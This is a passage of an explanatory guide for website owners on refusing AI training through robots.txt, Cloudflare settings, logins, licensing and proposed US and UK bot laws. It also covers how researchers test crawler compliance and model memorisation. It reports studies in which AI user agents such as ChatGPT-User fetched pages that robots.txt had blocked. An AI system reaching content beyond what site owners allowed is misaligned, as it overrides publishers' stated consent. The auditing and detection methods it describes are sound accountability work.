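The best evidence on training crawlers comes from Liu and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago. They set up two small websites and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers, while the other's listed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited, and seven of them obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and OAI-SearchBot.

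That is encouraging, but the test covered two unimportant sites and ended more than a year and a half before the companies' promise. The researchers' list of AI crawlers also left out Googlebot and Bingbot, which collect pages for Google and Microsoft.

Crawlers that act for users have a more mixed record:

| Crawler | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | Liu and colleagues, November 2024 | Read robots.txt and obeyed it |
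| ChatGPT-User | Cui and colleagues, March 2025 | Read robots.txt, then fetched a blocked page |
| ChatGPT-User | Chen and colleagues, September to November 2026 | Never requested robots.txt |
| Claude-User | Chen and colleagues, September to November 2026 | Requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests |

In the March 2025 test, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in a folder that their robots.txt had closed to ChatGPT-User. The log shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and the blocked page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT-User honoured the file. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's documentation now says that robots.txt rules may not apply, because a user initiates the visit. ChatGPT-User's current behaviour therefore fits OpenAI's stated policy, and a publisher that wants to keep it out has to block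 it at the server.

Chen and colleagues sent questions about their own test pages through the companies' programming interfaces. They tagged each web address to match every request to the service that made it, without relying on the name the service gave. Claude-User read robots.txt just before its first page request and then reused the rules for later pages. A crawler that works this way will produce a low percentage like ScalePost's even though it checks properly. But the researchers' robots.txt allowed everything, so the test doesn't show that Claude-User would have skipped a blocked page.

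Vendors report worse compliance. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI b 
requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit's business benefits from a high figure, and the figure includes bots from companies that have made no promises.

Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached blocked pages on about half of the European sites that named it. For Claude-User the figure was 9% of sites in Europe and 26% in North America, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that all three of its crawlers respect robots.txt. Some of those visits may have come from impostors, or from Claude-User using a saved copy of a site's rules after the site had changed them. A log with times and verified addresses could rule out both. A low count doesn't prove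 that a crawler is compliant, because, as PPC Land notes, a newer crawler may be so little known that few sites have written rules for it.

A site owner can run a small version of these tests. Search Engine World made pairs of similar pages, one open and the other blocked in robots.txt, and put a unique reference number on each. If an assistant repeats the number from the blocked page, the service has read that page, and the visit should appear in the log. If the assistant gives a wrong number and the log contains no visit, it invented the answer.

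### What a finished model can reveal

To find out whether a company trained a model on a page, outsiders have to look for traces of the page in the model. They can test the promise this way only on models that the company trains after it starts to honour the token.

One method is to test whether a model can reproduce text from a site that had refused. Cui and colleagues took 1,796 sentences from 14 sites that blocked AI crawlers, each with at most one exact match on Google. They gave each model the preceding sentence and asked for the next one. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many of its words matched the original in the same order, and treated 0.83 or more as a sign of memorisation.

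| Model | Sentences scoring 0.83 or more | Share of 1,796 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 65 | 3.6% |
| Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro | 112 | 6.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 95 | 5.3% |

The researchers report 382 matches across the commercial models they tested, but their counts for the four models add up to 305.

There are bigger reasons for caution. The prompt for the commercial models included the words of the missing sentence, and a capable model might put them in the right order without having seen the original. All the sentences also date from before 10 May 2023, and Google didn't announce Google-Extended until that September. A company could have collected the articles before the sites had any way to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also have learned the text from a licensed or resold copy.

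Their test for open models, whose inner workings anyone can examine, is more reliable. They checked it on a model with known training data, using 1,773 sentences from that data and 1,372 published after the model's release. In the half they kept for evaluation, every sentence the test flagged as training data had been in the training data. An older method, which relies on the probability the model assigns to a sentence, was right for 63% of the sentences it flagged. A method that flagged every sentence would have been right about 56% of the time.

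The new test avoids false alarms, but in exchange it misses much of the text that a model was trained on. Models don't memorise most of their training data, so a newspaper that can't extract its articles from a model has learned very little about whether the model was trained on them.

Planted text can make the evidence stronger. The newspaper could write 1,000 similar sentences about invented people, pick one at random to publish on a page that refuses training, and keep the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, a researcher measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the published sentence, that sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. But companies rarely let outsiders see these probabilities for their best models. A developer may also filter out odd pages or remove repeated text, and a model may not retain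 a sentence that appeared only once in its training data.

A comparison would help to interpret a negative result. The newspaper could publish 500 invented crossword clues in a folder where it allows training and 500 in a folder where it refuses, while letting crawlers fetch both. Suppose a later model can complete 40 clues from the first folder. If the company ignored the refusal, the model should be able to complete roughly as many from the second. If it can complete none from the second, the company has probably honoured the refusal. If it can complete none from either folder, the test shows nothing. Lawenda has called for experiments on sites that researchers control to find out whether crawlers obey each form of opt-out, and this design would extend the idea to training.

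Researchers have to turn off web search during any of these tests, or the model may look up the answer. An empty server log doesn't rule out a lookup. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another, sometimes for a day or more, so a chatbot can quote the newspaper without visiting its site again or having trained on its articles.

### What an outside audit would add

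An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the text of randomly chosen refused pages, instead of inferring what it contains from a model's answers. If a sample of 3,000 pages produced no matches, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refused pages were in the data.

The search would have to use the text of each page as well as its address, because copies from suppliers may arrive without the address. It would also have to cover fine-tuning data, which OpenAI's promise may not cover. The auditor would need the company's licences too, since a match might come from an archive the company had paid for. To decide whether a match broke the promise, the auditor would need to know what the site's robots.txt contained when the company collected the page or trained on it. A company that doesn't record this now can't reconstruct it reliably later, though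 publishers' dated copies would fill some of the gaps.

Public disclosure is easier to arrange but less informative. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The newspaper can learn from a summary that a company used pages from a particular website, but not whether the company left out pages whose owner had opted out.

The companies could also let owners enter a web address and see which preference the companies have recorded for it, and when. Google and Microsoft could show this in Search Console and Bing Webmaster Tools. An owner would then find out within days that a misspelt token or a firewall had hidden the refusal, rather than after the next model had been trained. The owner would still have to trust the company or an auditor about what happened in training.

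## How to limit copying that the instruction does not cover

Even if all four companies keep their promise, other organisations can copy a site's pages, and those copies may end up in training data or chatbots' answers. An owner can reduce this copying by restricting access to the pages, but that may turn away some readers and useful bots.

### What stays open after a refusal

| How the content gets out | What the four companies have committed to |
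|---|---|
| Another developer crawls the site to train its own models | Nothing, because the promise covers only their own training |
| A scraper that hides its identity copies the pages | No promise to avoid data from such scrapers |
| A supplier sells copies of the pages | No promise to stop buying them |
| A public archive of the web includes the pages | No promise to stop using such archives |
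| A company uses the pages for grounding | Google and Microsoft offer settings; OpenAI and Anthropic have search crawlers that a site can block |
| A chatbot opens a page because a user asked | Anthropic says Claude-User respects robots.txt; OpenAI says ChatGPT-User may not |

The best-known public archive is Common Crawl. A site can ask the archive's crawler, CCBot, not to copy its pages by adding a group for CCBot to robots.txt. This doesn't remove older copies, and researchers who use the archive will also lose access to the site's new pages.

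### Whether the companies have given up third-party data

Paul Bannister is chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites. He told Digiday that none of the four companies had promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying data from scrapers that ignore refusals. He called the token "completely useless" because the companies could get the content anyway.

He is right that the October announcements contain no such promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both listed third parties among the sources of training data for their 2025 models. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't solve this problem, because its rules on robots.txt apply only to crawlers that a company runs or has someone run on its behalf. An earlier draft also asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the data they bought had been collected in line with robots.txt, but the final version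 dropped this.

Under Kelley's definition, training on a bought copy of the newspaper's article is AI training, so a company that follows his draft has to leave that copy out. "Completely useless" is therefore an overstatement. But none of the four companies has explained how it would find such copies. Finding them in Common Crawl should be fairly easy, because the archive keeps each page's address and the robots.txt files that CCBot downloaded, but a supplier's collection may include neither.

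A publisher selling a licence can ask for a stronger commitment, a clause barring the AI company from training on the publisher's articles from any other source. Bannister would still add the token, as one of about 1,000 things a publisher has to do.

### How much scraping publishers see

Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace* reports figures that executives at three large publishers gave in October 2026. The figures measure different things.

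| Publisher | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | "Tens of millions" of AI crawler requests blocked, with 38 bots let in | Attempts that failed |
| Financial Times | About a million articles in eight hours | Attempts by a single account, whether or not they succeeded |
| Reach, owner of the Daily Mirror | More than 100 million in six months | Scrapes that succeeded |

Only Reach's figure, about 550,000 scrapes a day, measures content that scrapers copied, though many may be repeat copies of the same articles. The People Inc. figure counts requests, so it is not directly comparable with the far smaller figure of 30,000 crawlers a day that Jonathan Roberts gave at an earlier conference. None of the three figures shows how much of the copying was for training.

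### Blocking at the network

A content delivery network (CDN) can refuse a request or test the visitor before the request reaches the website, so a scraper can't get the page simply by ignoring robots.txt.

People Inc. began by blocking the AI crawlers it knew about. After months of adding new ones, it switched in January to blocking every bot it hadn't approved. Roberts told Digiday's audience that a list of bots to block was useless. Reuters also blocks by default, but Phil Andraos, who manages its digital business, said the method was "not always 100% foolproof".

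Blocking bots can be worthwhile even if some get through. An executive quoted in Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* argues that blocking all bots by default adds two seconds to most scrapers' requests and raises their costs. That may deter a company that copies millions of pages for resale, but it matters less to someone who wants only one guide to clock repair.

Blocking by default also stops bots that the site needs. Cloudflare's list of bot types includes feed readers, uptime monitors and the programs that make link previews for messaging apps. If the newspaper forgets to approve the preview programs, a resident who shares the article about the swimming pool may send her neighbours a link without a preview.

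The harm to human readers is harder to establish, because publishers report how many requests they block but not how many came from people. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, has warned that defences against crawlers make real users face more logins, subscription demands and captchas, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025).

The newspaper can estimate how many readers a block would affect by first testing visitors instead of refusing them. If the CDN challenges 2,000 visits a day and 100 visitors pass, many of those 100 are probably people. Other people will have given up, so the number of readers affected may be higher. The newspaper should loosen the rule before turning it into a block.

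### Cloudflare's settings

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, unless the owner chose to allow them. The change had less effect on Google and Apple, which use the same crawlers for search and AI. The Information reported that Cloudflare relied on robots.txt to refuse those crawlers, which is weaker than blocking them on the network.

A year later Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced a stricter plan for Cloudflare. From 15 September 2026, any site that blocked training crawlers would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot. Those sites would have had to give up search crawling to refuse training. Cloudflare dropped the plan in favour of a new option, as Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, explains. The Training control now has four settings, on free plans as well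 as paid ones:

| Setting | GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other crawlers used only for training | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Let in | Let in |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Let in for search, with a refusal of training in robots.txt where the company supports one |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages, even for search |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked, even for search |

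"Block" is dangerous for a site that depends on search because it now affects these search crawlers. It didn't before September, so an owner following an old guide could accidentally remove the site from Google. Cloudflare moved existing training blocks to "Disallow AI Training", according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*.

"Disallow AI Training" is usually the right option for the newspaper, but it makes Cloudflare block GPTBot and ClaudeBot from the press kit too, even if robots.txt allows them. If the newspaper has sold OpenAI a training licence, it also needs an exception for GPTBot in Cloudflare's settings. The option is six weeks older than the shared token, so Cloudflare may not add the shared group to robots.txt.

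A separate control, Agent, covers software such as ChatGPT-User that fetches pages for a user. Sites that had used the old "Block AI Bots" switch moved to a setting that blocks agents on pages with advertisements, which probably include most of the newspaper's articles. If the editors want ChatGPT to open an article when a reader asks about it, they have to set Agent to "Allow".

In its press release of 15 September, Cloudflare recommends that new sites with ads allow search, refuse training and block agents on pages that carry ads. It recommends that all other new sites allow all three uses. If the bicycle maker had joined in August 2025, Cloudflare would have blocked AI crawlers from its site by default, but it would now see a recommendation to let them in. That suits the bicycle maker, but not a site that sells subscriptions and carries no ads, which would see the same recommendation.

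Cloudflare's "Disallow AI Training" setting blocks crawlers that combine search and training unless Cloudflare has labeled the operator "Accountable". To get the label, an operator has to offer opt-outs from training and AI summaries, show site owners how it uses individual pages, and confirm publicly that refusing training won't affect ordinary search rankings. Apple, Google and Microsoft have the label, although an operator can earn it partly by promising to add features later. Search Engine Journal reported in September that Google planned to release page-level tools for Google-Extended within weeks. Such tools could let an owner confirm that Google had recorded a refusal.

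### Cryptographic identification

A CDN can safely approve a crawler only if it knows who sent it. Centinel, which sells bot protection to news and media sites, checked the names crawlers used from late June to 21 September. Digiday reports that 84% of requests made under the name GPTBot were fake, as were one in seven made under the name Googlebot on a typical site. Centinel has a commercial interest in high figures.

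With Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and the CDN checks the signature against the public one. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The check still works if the operator moves its crawler to a new IP address.

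If the CDN does the checking, the site owner has little to set up. Most of the work falls to crawler operators, who have to manage keys and sign every request. A site that required signatures would therefore also block legitimate bots whose operators hadn't adopted them, such as a university's research crawler.

### Logins and paywalls

A login protects an article only if the server withholds the text until the reader signs in. While CDN filtering relies on guesses about whether a visitor is a person, a login ties each visit to an account. The Financial Times could trace about a million attempts to one account this way, which was requesting roughly 35 articles a second. A limit of 200 articles a day would stop that account without affecting any ordinary reader.

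A paywall or login also strengthens a publisher's legal position. The four companies agreed in the Code of Practice that their crawlers would not circumvent paywalls, and in the United States a login is a better basis for a Section 1201 claim than robots.txt.

Some people who click a link to the article about the pool will leave when they see a registration form, and the newspaper will lose the ad views from those visits. It could keep the news open and put only the archive, which is more useful to scrapers than to most residents, behind a free login. If it lets search crawlers past the login so that its articles appear in search results, it still needs the shared opt-out, because Google and Microsoft will have the full text.

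### Really Simple Licensing

A refusal doesn't tell an AI company what it would have to pay for permission. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open format for stating terms and prices that software can read. The site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a separate licence file:

```
License: https://www.example.com/license.xml
```

In that file, the owner lists the pages on offer, the permitted uses and the terms for each. The terms might be free use with credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a page contributes to an answer. The newspaper could offer its council reports for grounding in exchange for credit and charge for training on its photographs. It could also keep the shared refusal in place, since a licence overrides the refusal.

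Publishing an RSL file is free and blocks no readers, but it doesn't make anyone pay, and the October promise doesn't cover RSL. A price is easier to enforce when a CDN refuses unlicensed crawlers.

Commercial services combine the two. *AI is eating your journalism*, a guide to publishers' tools, describes Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site charge a crawler for each request and was still in a private trial. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a new version, Pay Per Use, which charges for the use of content instead of for crawling. TollBit's marketplace lists more than 8,000 publishers, up from about 3,000 in January. This growth is in sellers, so the local newspaper should look for evidence of buyers before spending time on any of these services.

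### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Publishers in the United States want Congress to make bots identify themselves. The News/Media Alliance, their trade association, wrote the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

The sponsor's draft of 17 July, U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), defines a stealth bot as one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. A bot would have to state any planned use of the content, including training and grounding. The draft prohibits two things:

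- using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation
- disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI.

The Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of residents. The draft gives the newspaper no right to sue, so the newspaper would have to persuade the commission or a state attorney general to act. The draft also doesn't specify whether each request counts as a violation, which would greatly affect the possible penalty for a company that had scraped 100 million pages.

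The bill requires companies to disclose why their crawlers collect pages, but they do not have to stop if the newspaper refuses collection for training. The newspaper would still know which crawlers to block, and Google would have to disclose every purpose for which Googlebot collects a page.

Three representatives from both parties introduced the bill in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9915, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations (Editor and Publisher, *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*, 2026). Neither chamber has passed it. Unless both do so before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026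 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers. The bill has Democratic sponsors in each, so it could well return.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June, limited to news publishers, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill was still waiting for the governor's signature on 3 August, according to TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026), although a Bloomberg Government headline called New York the first state to ban such bots.

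The digital rights group EFF joined 18 civil society organisations in opposing the New York bill. They object that it would end anonymous automated access to the open web and let media outlets use subpoenas to identify bot operators without showing any misconduct. The federal draft has no such subpoena power, but it raises the same concern about anonymity. Its definition of a bot includes any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website, which could include an ordinary browser. A journalist who uses a script to monitor a company's website might have to disclose it to that company if the visits were likely to burden the site.

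### The British bill

Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, has proposed the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. It would require anyone who runs a bot that takes content to "say who you are and what you'll do with what you take", as he put it in InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites*. The bill would also create a register of operators, which the American draft would not.

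The UK bill is a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law without the government's help. Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues* calls government backing central to its chances. In June the bill was still at an early stage in the House of Commons. In mid-October a group of British and American publishers, including The Times, the Financial Times and Condé Nast, urged ministers to support it or introduce equivalent rules in the current session.

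### What to do first

A small site, such as the clock guide or the local newspaper, can do most of the useful work in an afternoon:

1. Add the shared group and the company-specific groups to robots.txt. Add CCBot if the owner also wants to stay out of Common Crawl.
2. If the site uses Cloudflare, set Training to "Disallow AI Training" and leave Search on "Allow". Then choose the Agent setting deliberately instead of accepting the preset.
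3. Open the live robots.txt to check that the shared group has survived.
4. Watch search traffic and readers' complaints for two weeks.
5. Consider stricter blocking only if bots are slowing the site or copies of its pages are appearing elsewhere.

A large publisher has more to protect and can afford to employ people to manage exceptions:

1. List the bots the business needs, including search crawlers, link previews, advertising checks and licensed AI companies.
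2. Challenge all other bots at the CDN, measure how many visitors pass, and start blocking only when few readers are being caught.
3. Put the most valuable archives behind a login, with a daily limit for each account.
4. Review syndication contracts for rights to resell articles as AI data, and ask AI companies in licensing talks to give up copies from other sources.
5. Publish prices through RSL or a marketplace once the blocks are working, because few companies will pay for pages they can still take for free.
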